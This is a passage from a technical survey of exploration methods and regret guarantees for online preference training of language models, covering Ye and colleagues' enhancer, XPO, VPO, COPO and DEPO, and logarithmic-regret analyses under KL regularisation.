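Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the strongest opponent's advantage over the main agent is at most ε in at least one of the T rounds. The main agent's policy in that round has a duality gap of at most 2ε.

The proof resembles the linear one. The maximum likelihood fit guarantees that the error of P̂_t on any pair of policies is at most w times their information ratio, where w is now ε/3. Since the main agent is an equilibrium of the fitted game, a real opponent can gain an advantage only through errors in P̂_t. The learner doesn't know which opponent is strongest, but the enhancer has the highest ratio, so w times that ratio bounds any opponent's advantage. The enhancer's squared ratios add up to at most d over T ≥ 2d rounds, so in at least one round the squared ratio is at most ½, which limits the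 error even on the most uncertain comparison.

The required number of votes is large. The following figures assume a million candidate models and δ = 0.05, and treat the eluder coefficient as fixed:

| Eluder coefficient | Target error ε | Rounds | Votes per round | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 20 | 738,000 | 15 million |
| 10 | 0.01 | 20 | 74 million | 1.5 billion |
| 100 | 0.1 | 200 | 8.2 million | 1.6 billion |

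These are worst-case numbers, and a real run might need far fewer votes. Greater accuracy requires larger batches but hardly any more rounds, which suits developers who retrain a model once a week. Doubling the eluder coefficient doubles the rounds and roughly quadruples the votes. The size of the class matters much less because it appears only inside a logarithm.

The theorem doesn't identify the good round. Ye and colleagues suggest using a validation set, but this is harder here than with a reward, because a policy's quality depends on an opponent that the validation set may not contain. The proof suggests that the learner could instead return the main agent from the round where the enhancer's information ratio is lowest, since it has already computed that ratio in every round.

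### From one good policy to a regret bound

Theorem 2 does not bound regret, but later papers describe it as a regret bound. Wu and colleagues write that the result implies O(√T) regret, and Nan and colleagues credit Ye and colleagues with an O(√T) bound that has no exponential dependence on the KL parameter. These descriptions treat T as the length of the whole run, whereas in Theorem 2 it is a fixed number of rounds, such as 20.

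The connection comes from the factor 1/ε² in the number of votes, which means that the error after N votes is of order 1/√N. Average regret falls at the same rate when total regret grows as √N. A regret bound guarantees one good policy, but the converse fails because a guarantee for one policy doesn't bound the regret in other rounds. Using only the theorem's statement, a learner could explore until it had a policy with error ε and then use that policy for the rest of the run. The best choice of ε gives regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. With all constants set to 1, regret over a million rounds would be about 19,000, compared with 1,000 under a √T bound.

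The later papers are right that the method can achieve a √T rate, though seeing this from the proof takes a second look. With one vote per round, the main agent's shortfall in round t is at most wΓ_t, where w is now of order √(log(T|𝒫|/δ)) and Γ_t is the enhancer's ratio. The squares of the ratios, each capped at 1, sum to at most d, so the capped ratios sum to at most √(dT). Regret is therefore of order √(dT log(T|𝒫|/δ)).

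### Why exp(1/β) doesn't appear

The expressions for T and m in Theorem 2 don't contain β, so a smaller KL weight changes the equilibrium policy but doesn't increase the number of votes needed to find it under the guarantee.

Exponential factors usually enter when a learner gathers data with one policy but needs to learn about another. Wu and colleagues, for example, always draw the second response from the reference policy. Any policy that could be optimal assigns each response a probability between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. A response that is likely under the optimal policy can therefore be very rare in the data, and their proof includes a factor of exp(1/β) to cover this case.

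The enhancer makes that conversion unnecessary, so the proofs never divide one policy's probabilities by another's. They use the class of models to link the collected comparisons to the strongest opponent. If the candidate models' predictions about that opponent still differed, the enhancer would have found a comparison on which they differed at least as much, and the judge would have voted on it. This holds however rarely the reference policy produces the response.

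The bounds can still contain other large factors. For linear Bradley-Terry rewards, Ye and colleagues bound the information ratio by (1 + e^B) times the uncertainty U, where B limits the size of the reward weights. Xiong and colleagues' vote count contains 1/γ², which also grows exponentially with B, and raising B from 1 to 5 multiplies it by about 875. Both factors depend on the scale of the rewards, which is a property of the judge, whereas the developer chooses β. The eluder coefficient can also be very large, as in the earlier example with one good response among n.

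The theorem does not count the work of the enhancer's search. In the three-response instance with β = 0.01, that search has to find response a, which the reference policy produces about once in 70 billion attempts. This is trivial with only three responses to search. But if the only way to search a real model's responses were to sample from the reference policy, the learner would still need an exponential number of samples. It would avoid only the votes on them, which is a real benefit when people cast the votes.

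### Why the enhancer does the exploring

In the textbook approach to exploration, called optimism, the learner adds an uncertainty bonus to its estimate of each option's value, then picks the option with the highest total. Wu and colleagues count the enhancer as a second form of optimism, which leaves the value estimate unchanged and uses a separate policy to seek out uncertainty.

Ye and colleagues prefer the enhancer mainly for computational reasons. It leaves the main agent's problem as an ordinary preference game, for which approximate solvers already exist. Uncertainty about a pair is the same whichever response comes first, so adding a bonus to both win probabilities would make them sum to more than 1. The result would no longer be a preference model, so it couldn't be given to the Nash equilibrium oracle, which accepts only preference models from the class. Their algorithm for fixed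 datasets gives an idea of the computation needed without an enhancer. It builds caution into the value estimate and has to optimise over the policy, the opponent and the preference model all at once.

The split also suits developers, because the main agent they keep is always the best guess from the data so far, with no bonus pulling it towards strange responses. The learner needs a second policy anyway, since votes only measure differences between responses. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same split for models that solve mathematics problems over several steps with a code interpreter. The learner estimates how the environment will respond as well as what the judge prefers, and the exploration policy still seeks out uncertainty relative to the main agent.

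In the basic version of Ye and colleagues' algorithm, the enhancer has no guarantee of its own and may produce poor responses indefinitely. They therefore propose a variant that limits the search to policies satisfying

β KL(π′‖π_t) ≤ w(Γ_t(π_t, π′) + Γ_t(π_t, π_t)).

With high probability, the strongest opponent satisfies this condition, so the main agent's guarantee still holds. In the three-response instance, moving from b to a adds ¼ to the KL penalty whatever the value of β, and the information is initially worth ½, so the limit doesn't exclude the response the learner needs to find. The enhancer improves along with the main agent, but more slowly. When the main agent's error is ε, the bound on the enhancer's error is of order √ε, so if the main agent is within 0.01 of equilibrium, the enhancer may still be off by about 0.1. This second guarantee also requires a limit on how far any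 policy's log-probabilities can move from the reference policy's, and the batch size grows with the fourth power of that limit. Since those log-probabilities can move by as much as 1/β, a small KL weight raises the number of votes here, though only polynomially.

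## Exploring through an extra term in the preference loss

The enhancer's guarantee depends on a search that may be impossible to run on a language model. Xie and colleagues write that it is unclear whether anyone could implement Ye and colleagues' method faithfully, and point out that Ye and colleagues used a heuristic only loosely inspired by the theory in their own experiments. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, write that constructing confidence intervals is extremely difficult for neural networks in general, let alone language models.

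The second approach puts the exploration into a differentiable loss, which developers can already minimise by gradient descent. The main example is XPO, which adds a single term to the online DPO loss. The term takes one extra line of code and needs only log-probabilities that the DPO loss already computes, so it adds almost no computation. If it gives the same statistical guarantee as searching for an enhancer, there is little reason to attempt that search.

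### Reading a reward from a policy

XPO's derivation begins with the same rearranged closed form as DPO's:

β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − V*(x).

Here V*(x) = β log Z(x) is the best achievable value for the prompt. For any other policy, β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward. If β = 0.1 and a policy gives one response e⁵ times as often as the reference does, that response's implicit reward is 0.5 higher than it would be if its probability hadn't changed. The DPO loss fits differences in implicit reward between responses to the preference data.

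An optimistic learner would act on the reward function with the highest achievable value among those that fit the votes well. But votes determine rewards only up to a constant. Adding 10 to every reward raises the achievable value by 10 without changing any predicted vote, so the value must be measured against a baseline, such as the average reward of the reference policy's responses.

Let f be a candidate reward function, π_f its optimal policy and V_f its best achievable value. Averaging the equation above over responses from the reference policy gives

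V_f − E_ref[f] = −β E_ref[log(π_f(y)/π_ref(y))].

The left side is the improvement f predicts over the reference's average reward. On the right, only log π_f changes between candidates. Lowering the average log-probability that π_f assigns to reference responses is therefore the same as raising the predicted improvement.

This method explores by making familiar responses less likely, including the good ones. Probabilities add up to 1, so a policy can make better responses more likely only by taking probability away from responses the reference policy already favours. Training then has to use the preference labels to determine which familiar responses should keep their probability.

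### The algorithm

XPO starts with π₁ = π_ref and no data. Round t runs as follows:

1. A prompt x_t arrives. The learner samples one response y_t from the current policy and another, ỹ_t, from the reference policy.
2. The judge votes, and the learner adds the labelled pair to the dataset.
3. The next policy is the one in the class Π that minimises

α Σ log π(ỹ_i|x_i) + the sum of the DPO losses on all pairs so far,

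where the first sum runs over all the reference responses up to round t. After T rounds the learner returns the policy with the highest value, which it can estimate with validation data.

In the two-response example where online DPO stalled (β = 0.01), the DPO loss after the first pair is almost certainly the same for π_ref and π*, and the extra term breaks the tie. The dull response has a log-probability of about 0 under π_ref and about −37.5 under π*, so any positive α makes the learner choose π*. In the second round, the judge compares the good response with the dull one.

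Optimism can also lead the learner to a worse policy. Suppose the two responses are equally good, which makes π_ref the best policy. The learner still switches to the optimistic policy after the first round, and then loses 1/8 in every round because of the KL penalty. The reference response lets the learner correct this, because each vote compares the rare response with the dull one. The votes split evenly, although the optimistic policy's implicit reward predicts a 62% win rate for the rare response. Each vote therefore adds about 0.031 more, on average, to the optimistic policy's DPO loss than to π_ref's, and the learner eventually switches back.

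If both responses came from the optimistic policy, the judge would compare the rare response with itself in nearly every round. The dull response would not appear for about 10¹⁶ rounds, and until then nothing would correct the mistake. Using a reference response also prevents the earlier failure, in which a learner got stuck at the mirror image of the optimum after one unlucky vote.

The theory allows the second response to come from the reference policy, any other fixed policy, or a random choice among all the policies so far. One drawback of the basic version is that half of the responses the judge sees never get better than the reference model's, though regret doesn't count these responses.

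The size of α determines how long the learner persists with a wrong guess. In the example with equal responses, the extra term favours the optimistic policy by 37.5α in every round, whether or not the vote was informative. If α is above about 0.0008, this exceeds the 0.031 that each vote contributes against it, and the learner never abandons that policy. With a smaller α, the learner alternates between the two policies and retests the rare response in a fraction α/0.0008 of the rounds. The theorem sets α in proportion to 1/√T, so the number of wasted tests grows as √T, and regret grows with it.

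### The guarantee for XPO

Theorem 3.1 of Xie and colleagues concerns the best policy of the run. With probability at least 1 − δ, it falls short of π* by at most a constant times

(V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √(C_cov log(|Π|T/δ) log²T / T).

The symbols mean the following:

- T is the number of rounds, with one vote in each.
- R_max is the highest possible reward, and the lowest is 0. The factor e^(2R_max) comes from the flat part of the sigmoid.
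- V_max limits the implicit rewards. For every policy in the class and every response, β log(π/π_ref) lies between −V_max and V_max.
- |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Standard arguments extend the result to infinite classes.
- C_cov is the coverability of the class.

Reaching an error of ε therefore requires on the order of C_cov log|Π|/ε² votes. The proof bounds the average shortfall over all rounds, so it also gives total regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

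The bound has no factor of exp(1/β). The KL weight β enters only through V_max, which is at most about R_max if each policy in the class is optimal for some reward in the allowed range. A developer can therefore let β shrink as T grows, and the theorem then gives a guarantee for the unpenalised reward, which would not be possible with a bound containing exp(1/β).

In the two-response example, R_max is 1, V_max is 3/8, C_cov is at most 2 and the class contains two policies. If the unspecified constant were 1 and δ were 0.05, the theorem would guarantee an error of 0.1 after about 170 million votes, for any small β. Comparing that figure with the earlier lower bound for online DPO proves an advantage for XPO only when β is below about 0.006. XPO's actual advantage in the example is far larger, because it tries the good response in the second round.

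Coverability can also be very large. For a single prompt, C_cov is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives to that response. If the class contains, for each of n responses, a policy that nearly always gives that response, C_cov is about n. The assumption on V_max guarantees only that C_cov is at most exp(V_max/β), so an exponential dependence on 1/β can return if the policy class is rich. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that KL regularisation does not meaningfully limit coverability when β is small. The theorem helps most when the structure of the class makes C_cov much smaller than exp(V_max/β).

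Their more general version replaces C_cov with a quantity of the same kind as the eluder coefficient of Ye and colleagues. For rewards linear in d features, the shortfall is of order d/√T, ignoring factors that depend on R_max. Xiong and colleagues achieved the same dependence on d and T by searching for the most uncertain enhancer, so moving exploration into the loss does not require more votes in this case.

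### The proof in four steps

**Split the shortfall.** Let e_π(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y) be the gap between the implicit and the true reward. The value J(π) is the average of −e_π over the policy's own responses. For π*, the gap is the same constant for every response. A few lines of algebra then give

J(π*) − J(π) = β E_ref[log π(y) − log π*(y)] + (E_π[e_π] − E_ref[e_π]).

The first term measures a lack of optimism and is positive when π predicts less improvement over the reference than π* does. The second measures the implicit reward's prediction error on the difference between the policy's own responses and the reference's. For the learner stuck at π_ref, the prediction error is already zero, so greater accuracy on its own comparisons would not help. The lack of optimism accounts for the entire shortfall of 3/8.

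The votes limit errors only on pairs that earlier policies produced. Coverability limits how often a new policy can concentrate on responses that all earlier policies gave little probability. So a learner with small errors on past pairs can make a large error on the next pair only a limited number of times.

XPO's loss is, in effect, a sample estimate of the first term plus a weighted squared error on past pairs. Both parts are zero for π\*. The class contains π\* and the learner picks the policy with the lowest loss, so the learner's total can exceed zero only by sampling noise.

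A larger α increases a term in the bound proportional to C_cov, while a smaller α magnifies the sampling noise. Choosing α to balance the two gives the rate √(C_cov log|Π|/T).

### Assumptions, and a loss that is hard to minimise

The third step assumes that the class contains π*. This assumption, called realisability, is standard, but nobody can check it for a language model. The limit on log-ratios, V_max, is easier to work with, and Xie and colleagues describe it as measurable and controllable. Strictly, though, the limit has to hold for every response, and sampling can only measure it on typical ones. The recommended α also depends on C_cov and R_max, which developers don't know, so in practice they have to tune α.

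The proof also requires deterministic dynamics. Xie and colleagues treat a response as a sequence of actions, one per token, and each token leads to exactly one new state, the text so far with that token added. Ordinary text generation satisfies this, but a conversation in which a user replies unpredictably between the model's turns does not. Part of the reward then depends on chance, so the equation between log-ratio and reward no longer holds for each sequence separately, and Xie and colleagues believe the DPO loss would need changing. They also assume the Bradley-Terry model and leave general preferences to later work.

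The most serious difficulty is computational. Suppose the policies have the form π_ref exp(θ·φ/β)/Z, with known features φ and weights θ. Z cancels in the DPO loss, leaving an ordinary logistic regression that is convex in θ. Z does not cancel in XPO's extra term, which contains the concave function −log Z, so the total loss can have many local minima. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to become harder as β falls. As β approaches 0, with a suitable α, the objective becomes a standard form of optimism that has no efficient implementation in general. The loss is convex when β is above roughly R_max, but exploration matters least in that range.

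In the two-response example, the exact minimiser jumps from π_ref to π* after one round. Ordinary gradient descent, however, changes the log-odds of the good response at a rate proportional to that response's current probability, so when β is small, a learner that starts from π_ref would hardly move. The learner no longer needs exponentially many votes, but it needs exponential computation instead, much as it did with the enhancer's search. Gradients might behave better in a real model, which shares parameters between responses, but the theorem simply assumes an exact minimiser. That is also a computational oracle, though a milder one than an oracle that solves a game, because developers can at least run gradient descent on the loss and see how far it gets.

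### Related bonuses

Two other groups proposed nearly the same idea in the same week of May 2024. Mei and colleagues call their method VPO, and *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) introduces SELM. Two later methods tie the bonus more closely to past data. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose COPO in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that designed INPO, propose DEPO in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

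| Method | What the bonus does | What is proved (up to logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | Lowers the likelihood of reference responses | Average shortfall (V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √(C_cov log\|Π\|/T) |
| VPO | Lowers the likelihood of responses from a chosen calibration policy | Regret exp(2C + C/β) √(κdT), for linear rewards |
| SELM | Favours reward functions with a high achievable value | No bound on the number of votes |
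| COPO | Favours responses that past data rarely contain | Regret of about (d/γ)√T, for linear rewards |
| DEPO | Favours responses with a high optimistic win rate, allowing more for unfamiliar pairs | Preference regret e^(O(S)) d√T, for linear rewards |

In the table, d is the number of features, C and S limit the size of the reward weights, and γ is the slope of the sigmoid from the previous section.

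In **VPO**, Mei and colleagues fit a reward by maximum likelihood with a bonus for the value achievable under that reward. To fix the reward's arbitrary additive constant, they require the reward to average zero over responses from a fixed calibration policy. The bonus then reduces to −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, this is XPO's term. They interpret XPO and SELM as variants of VPO with other calibration policies. They also reverse the bonus's sign for fixed datasets, where the learner should be cautious about rewards it can't test.

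VPO differs from XPO mainly in drawing both responses from the current policy. In the example with equal responses, it would switch to the optimistic policy and then compare the rare response with itself, so it would have almost no chance of discovering the mistake. The factor of exp(2C + C/β) in the theorem accounts for such cases. With C = 1, it is about 160,000 at β = 0.1 and about 2 × 10⁴⁴ at β = 0.01. The theorem also divides the recommended α by this factor, so a developer who followed it at β = 0.01 would effectively turn exploration off. The theorem's remaining constant, κ, is the largest ratio between the calibration and reference probabilities.

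**SELM** also adds optimism when fitting the reward. This makes the problem two-level, because each candidate reward has its own best policy. That policy has a closed form, which solves the inner level, and writing the reward in terms of the policy leaves a single loss like DPO's. Xie and colleagues note that SELM has no guarantee on the number of votes it needs.

**COPO.** Bai and colleagues object that earlier bonuses mostly use the model's own likelihoods to push it away from past policies, and ignore how confident the learner is about the reward. The objection applies only partly to XPO. Its extra term ignores confidence, but the DPO loss counteracts the term more strongly where there are more votes, which is how XPO recovers from wrong guesses.

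COPO's theory uses standard optimism, with a bonus for uncertainty. Bai and colleagues state that if every prompt-response pair has its own feature, this bonus equals an average of 1/√(N + λ), where N is the number of times the pair has appeared. With λ = 1, a new response gets a count bonus of 1 and one that has appeared 99 times gets 0.1. By the triangle inequality, however, the count-based average is larger than the uncertainty bonus unless the policy always gives the same response to a single prompt.

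Long answers almost never repeat exactly, so COPO estimates counts with a small network rather than counting exact strings. Each time a prompt-response pair appears, the learner flips a set of coins and trains the network to predict the results from the language model's internal representation of the pair. The best prediction for a pair that has appeared m times is the average of m random results of +1 or −1. The mean square of that average is 1/m, which gives 1 for a pair seen once and about 0.01 for a pair seen 100 times. Similar responses have similar representations, so they share a count. The √T theorem covers the linear method with exact optimisation, but not this network or its combination with the DPO loss.

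In the DEPO paper, Zhang and colleagues criticise bonuses defined as averages over the current policy's own responses. Past comparisons cover only a small part of the response space, so such averages are hard to estimate. If a few unlucky comparisons make a kind of response look bad, the policy stops producing it. That kind of response then nearly disappears from the average that defines the bonus, so the mistake can last for many rounds.

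This criticism of COPO is fair, because COPO's bonus does not encourage responses that the current policy never samples. Zhang and colleagues also apply it to XPO and VPO, where it fits less well because those methods average over a fixed policy's responses.

DEPO measures the uncertainty of each pair with the same formula as Xiong and colleagues, √(vᵀV⁻¹v). It takes the features from a frozen copy of the language model and compresses them to 512 numbers. In the theoretical version, the learner adds this uncertainty to the predicted reward difference, converts the sum to a win probability, and averages that probability over responses from the policy under consideration. The theorem bounds preference regret, which is the total difference between the win rates of π* and π_t against the policy that supplies the second response.

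Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that adapts to the data. It replaces d√T with √(dT/ν) plus a fixed term of √d/ν², where ν is the least amount by which an average comparison covers any direction in feature space. This bound can improve on the worst-case bound only in constants and logarithmic factors, although they argue that it can be tighter. They limit the length of each feature vector to 1, so an average comparison can't cover all d directions by more than 1/d. This makes ν at most 1/d and √(dT/ν) at least d√T.

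The theoretical bonus is an average over the policy's own responses, so computing it exactly would require repeated sampling during training. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues train on a different loss that sums over past pairs. Raising the likelihood of the second response increases the bonus in that loss but lowers it in the theoretical version. In the two-response example, after a first pair with two dull responses, the theoretical bonus favours π* because it predicts a win for the good response. The practical bonus is 0.50 for π_ref and 0.41 for π*, so the learner stays at π_ref, as online DPO does. By contrast, the theorems for XPO and VPO apply to the loss that developers would train on, provided that training finds its minimum.

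## How KL regularisation lowers regret from square-root to logarithmic growth

Most of the bounds so far grow as √T, the usual rate for learners with no KL penalty. Newer proofs make fuller use of the penalty and guarantee regret that grows only as log T. The bound improves because, with a KL penalty, a small error in the estimated reward adds regret proportional to the square of the error.

### The cost of a small error

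Suppose the learner has an estimate r̂ of the true reward r*, and uses the policy that is optimal for the estimate, π̂ ∝ π_ref exp(r̂/β). Write Δ = r̂ − r* for the error on each response. As shown earlier, any policy falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from π*. Dividing the closed form for π̂ by the one for π* gives

π̂(y)/π*(y) = exp(Δ(y)/β) / E_π*[exp(Δ/β)],

and therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) = β KL(π̂‖π*) = E_π̂[Δ] − β log E_π*[exp(Δ/β)].

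When the errors are small, both terms on the right are close to the average error, so they nearly cancel. Their difference is about Var(Δ)/(2β), where the variance is over responses from π*. It is a variance because adding the same amount to every estimated reward doesn't change the policy.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved a version that holds for errors of any size:

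β KL(π̂‖π*) ≤ (1/β) E_π̃[(r̂ − r*)²].

Here π̃ is the optimal policy for some reward function that lies between r* and r̂.

If the reference policy gives two responses equally often, β = 1 and the true reward gap is 1, the optimal policy gives the better response 73.1% of the time. A learner that overestimates the gap by 0.1 gives that response 75.0% of the time, and its regret is about 0.00095 per round. If it overestimates the gap by 0.2, its regret is about 0.0037 per round, nearly four times as much.

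Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward, so a small error in the learner's estimates either changes nothing or makes it switch to another response. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 0.1, and the learner's estimate of this gap is off by 0.11 in the wrong direction. With no penalty, the learner picks the worse response every time and loses 0.1 per round. With β = 1, it picks each response almost half the time, which is nearly optimal, and loses about 0.0015 per round.

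Squaring the error gives a tighter bound only when the error is small compared with β. Let e be the largest difference between the errors on any two responses. The formula for the shortfall implies that the learner loses at most e²/(8β), and also at most e. If e = 0.1, the squared bound is 0.00125 when β = 1, far below e, but 0.125 when β = 0.01, which is above e.

Suppose the reward has d unknown parameters. After t rounds, a good estimate typically has a squared error of about d/t. The loss in round t is then about d/(βt), and the total regret over T rounds is about (d/β) log T. Without the KL penalty, the loss in round t can be as large as the error itself, √(d/t), which gives a total of about 2√(dT). For d = 1, β = 1 and a million rounds, the total is about 14 with the penalty and 2,000 without it.

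This calculation assumes that the estimate is accurate on responses drawn from π̃. But the learner's data come from policies it has already used, and π̃ depends on the unknown true reward. Most of the work in the newer proofs goes into handling this mismatch between the data and π̃.

### Starting from a reference policy with good coverage

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues closed this gap by assuming that the reference policy covers the response space well. Their coverage coefficient D² compares the most that two candidate reward functions can disagree on any single response with their average disagreement over the reference policy's responses. If D² is small, an estimate that is accurate on the reference policy's responses is reasonably accurate everywhere.

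Their learner collects data in just two stages:

1. It draws m responses from the reference policy, observes their rewards, fits a reward function, and computes the optimal policy for that function.
2. It draws n more responses from this intermediate policy, refits the reward on all the data, and returns the new optimal policy.

The first stage needs about D²/β² samples, enough to bring the error on every response below β. The probabilities under the intermediate policy are then within a factor of e⁴ (about 55) of those under π̃. Samples from the intermediate policy can therefore be used to measure the errors on responses that π̃ is likely to produce, and about 1/(βε) of them are enough to come within ε of the optimum. Both sample sizes also contain a factor of log N, where N is the number of candidate reward functions.

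With β = 0.1, D² = 100 and a target error of ε = 0.001, the two stages need about 10,000 samples each, ignoring constants and log N. A method that needed 1/ε² samples would use a million. Zhao and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can in general use fewer samples than the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε², times log N, even when coverage is good. The faster rate, 1/(βε), therefore applies only when ε is smaller than β.

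When the learner sees preferences instead of rewards, both stages need e^B times as many samples, where B is the largest possible reward. This familiar factor doesn't depend on β. It arises because the sigmoid is nearly flat when the reward gap is large, so each preference reveals little about the size of the gap.

The coverage assumption excludes the cases in which exploration is hard, so this result alone doesn't show that the KL penalty makes exploration easier. In the two-response example where online DPO stalled, the reference policy gives the good response so rarely that D² is about 270,000 at β = 0.01, and the first stage would need about 2.7 billion samples. Zhao and colleagues argue that good coverage is realistic because reference models can already solve most mathematics problems when allowed several attempts, and this may well hold for many prompts.

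### Optimism in place of coverage

A year later, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coverage assumption by using optimism. In each round, their algorithm, KL-UCB, does the following:

1. Fit r̂ to all past rewards by least squares.
2. Add a bonus b(x,y) to the estimate for every response. The bonus is proportional to how much the candidate reward functions that fit past data can still disagree about that response, and it is at most 1.
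3. Sample a response from the optimal policy for the inflated reward, π_t ∝ π_ref exp((r̂ + b)/β), and observe its reward.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

(1/β) d log(NT/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension of the class of N candidate reward functions. The bound contains 1/β but no exp(1/β). Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes it ten times larger.

Earlier proofs also used optimism but gave only √T regret. The bonus b is large enough that, with high probability, r̂ + b is never below the true reward. The usual argument then bounds the learner's shortfall by 2 E[b], twice the average bonus on its own responses. As in the proofs for the enhancer, these bonuses can add up to about √(dT). Deriving this bound involves dropping a term that measures how much better π_t is than π* for the inflated reward. Zhao and colleagues identify this as the step where earlier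 analyses lost the benefit of the penalty.

The new proof keeps the discarded term, which leads back to a squared error averaged over an unknown policy between π* and π_t. At this point optimism has a second use. Because every error is now an overestimate, the responses with the largest errors are also the ones whose probability the learner inflates most. Moving from π* towards π_t therefore shifts probability onto the responses with larger errors, and the average squared error is greatest at π_t itself. This gives

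J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ (4/β) E_π_t[b²].

The average is over the policy that generates the next response, so the learner collects data from the same distribution that appears in the bound. The squared bonuses therefore sum to at most about d, up to logarithmic factors, and the regret bound follows.

For β = 1 and an average bonus of about 0.01, the old bound is 0.02 per round and the new one is 0.0004. For β = 0.01 and the same bonus, the new bound is 0.04, so the old one is tighter. Both bounds hold for the same algorithm, so a learner doesn't have to choose between them in advance.

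If the learner drops the bonus, some errors are underestimates, and the average squared error may not be greatest at the learner's own policy. Logarithmic regret is still possible, but the known proofs for greedy sampling give bounds with a factor exponential in 1/β. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026), this factor is e^(2/β).

KL-UCB uses three computational oracles, which compute a least-squares fit over the whole class, calculate the bonus for any response, and sample exactly from the optimal policy for the inflated reward. It also uses observed rewards rather than votes. Zhao and colleagues justify this by noting that reasoning models are often trained by checking directly whether an answer is correct, and they say standard techniques would extend the result to votes. For problems with H steps, they prove a similar logarithmic bound with an extra factor of H².

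They also suggest that the faster rate may help explain why language models can improve so much from preference training, sometimes with only tens of thousands of samples. The result fits that observation but is weak evidence for the explanation, because pretraining gives a language model a far better start than the learners in most reinforcement learning experiments have.

### When the square root returns

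The bound (1/β) d log T cannot be tight for small β, because it becomes infinite as β approaches 0, while learners without any penalty can still achieve √T. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies almost exactly where regret changes from one rate to the other. It covers the simplest possible case, a single prompt with K responses, where the reward of one response gives no information about the others.

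This version of KL-UCB gives each response a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried it. The squared bonus is then proportional to 1/n. Over a whole run, one response adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or about log T, to the sum of squared bonuses, and K responses add about K log T. The bonus contains another logarithm, so the regret is of order (K/β) log²T. The earlier general theorem gives K² instead of K in this case.

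Ji and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better. Suppose the reference policy is uniform and half of the responses have rewards above or below ½ by √(K/t). After t rounds, no learner has enough data to tell which of these rewards are above ½ and which are below. By the second-order formula, this uncertainty adds about K/(βt) to the regret in that round. Summing over rounds gives a lower bound of order (K/β) log(Tβ²/K). These rewards change with t, while a real problem has fixed rewards, so the proof draws the rewards from a continuous range that makes the problem hard at every time scale.

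When the penalty is weak, the regret is of order √(KT log T), and they proved a lower bound of order √(KT) for nearly the same range of β. The two regimes meet at

1/β = √(T/K), or equivalently T = K/β².

At this point, the typical error, √(K/t), has fallen to about β. Before then, the errors are too large for squaring to help. The table shows how many rounds it takes to get there.

| β | Crossover with 4 responses | Crossover with 1,000 responses |
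|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 rounds | 100,000 rounds |
| 0.01 | 40,000 rounds | 10 million rounds |
| 0.002 | 1 million rounds | 250 million rounds |

Ji and colleagues simulated the case with four responses and a million rounds, for which the crossover is at 1/β = 500. They varied the reward gaps and recorded the largest regret for each value of β. Without a penalty, this regret grew as √T after the first hundred rounds. With a penalty, it grew more and more slowly, especially for larger β.

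Because of the extra logarithms, the guaranteed advantage starts later than the crossover. With four responses, a million rounds and both hidden constants equal to 1, (K/β) log²T is smaller than √(KT log T) only when β is above about 0.1. Ji and colleagues suspect that the additional log T comes from their proof method.

Part of the improvement also comes from measuring regret against π*, which itself gives up some reward to stay near the reference policy. In the example with β = 1 and a reward gap of 1, π* gives the worse response 27% of the time, so it earns about 0.27 less reward per round than a policy that always gives the better response. None of this shortfall counts as regret. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret might do poorly when measured by ordinary regret.

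A developer who cares only about reward would have to lower β along with the target error ε, so that the reward lost to the penalty also stays below ε. With β close to ε, a requirement of 1/(βε) samples becomes 1/ε² again. The faster rate therefore benefits developers who want the model to stay near its starting point, for instance because they don't trust the reward far from it, but it doesn't make the highest-reward response easier to find.

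### Logarithmic regret in preference games

With general preferences, the equilibrium has no closed form, but the argument still works if we hold one player fixed. Let π̂ be the equilibrium of the game with estimated win probabilities P̂, and let an opponent play against it in the real game. The opponent then faces an ordinary reward problem, in which the reward of a response is its win rate against π̂.

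The opponent's best policy, π†, is the closed-form optimum for the true win rates P*(y ≻ π̂). Because π̂ is an equilibrium of the estimated game, it is the closed-form optimum for the estimated win rates P̂(y ≻ π̂). When π̂ plays itself, the value is exactly ½. The strongest opponent's advantage is therefore

β KL(π̂‖π†) ≤ (1/β) E_π̃[(P̂(y ≻ π̂) − P*(y ≻ π̂))²],

where π̃ now lies between π† and π̂. Errors in the win probabilities cost their square, just as errors in the reward did.

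Nayak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games*, used this idea to prove the first logarithmic regret bounds for KL-regularised games. They assume that the payoff of each pair of actions is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the learner observes it with noise. A vote is a noisy observation of a win probability, so the assumption covers preference games with linear win probabilities. Their algorithm, OMG, runs as follows:

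1. Fit the payoffs to past observations by least squares.
2. Compute the equilibrium of the fitted game.
3. For each player, add an uncertainty bonus in that player's favour and compute the best response to the other player's equilibrium policy.
4. Observe one payoff for each of these best responses, played against the equilibrium policy it was computed for.

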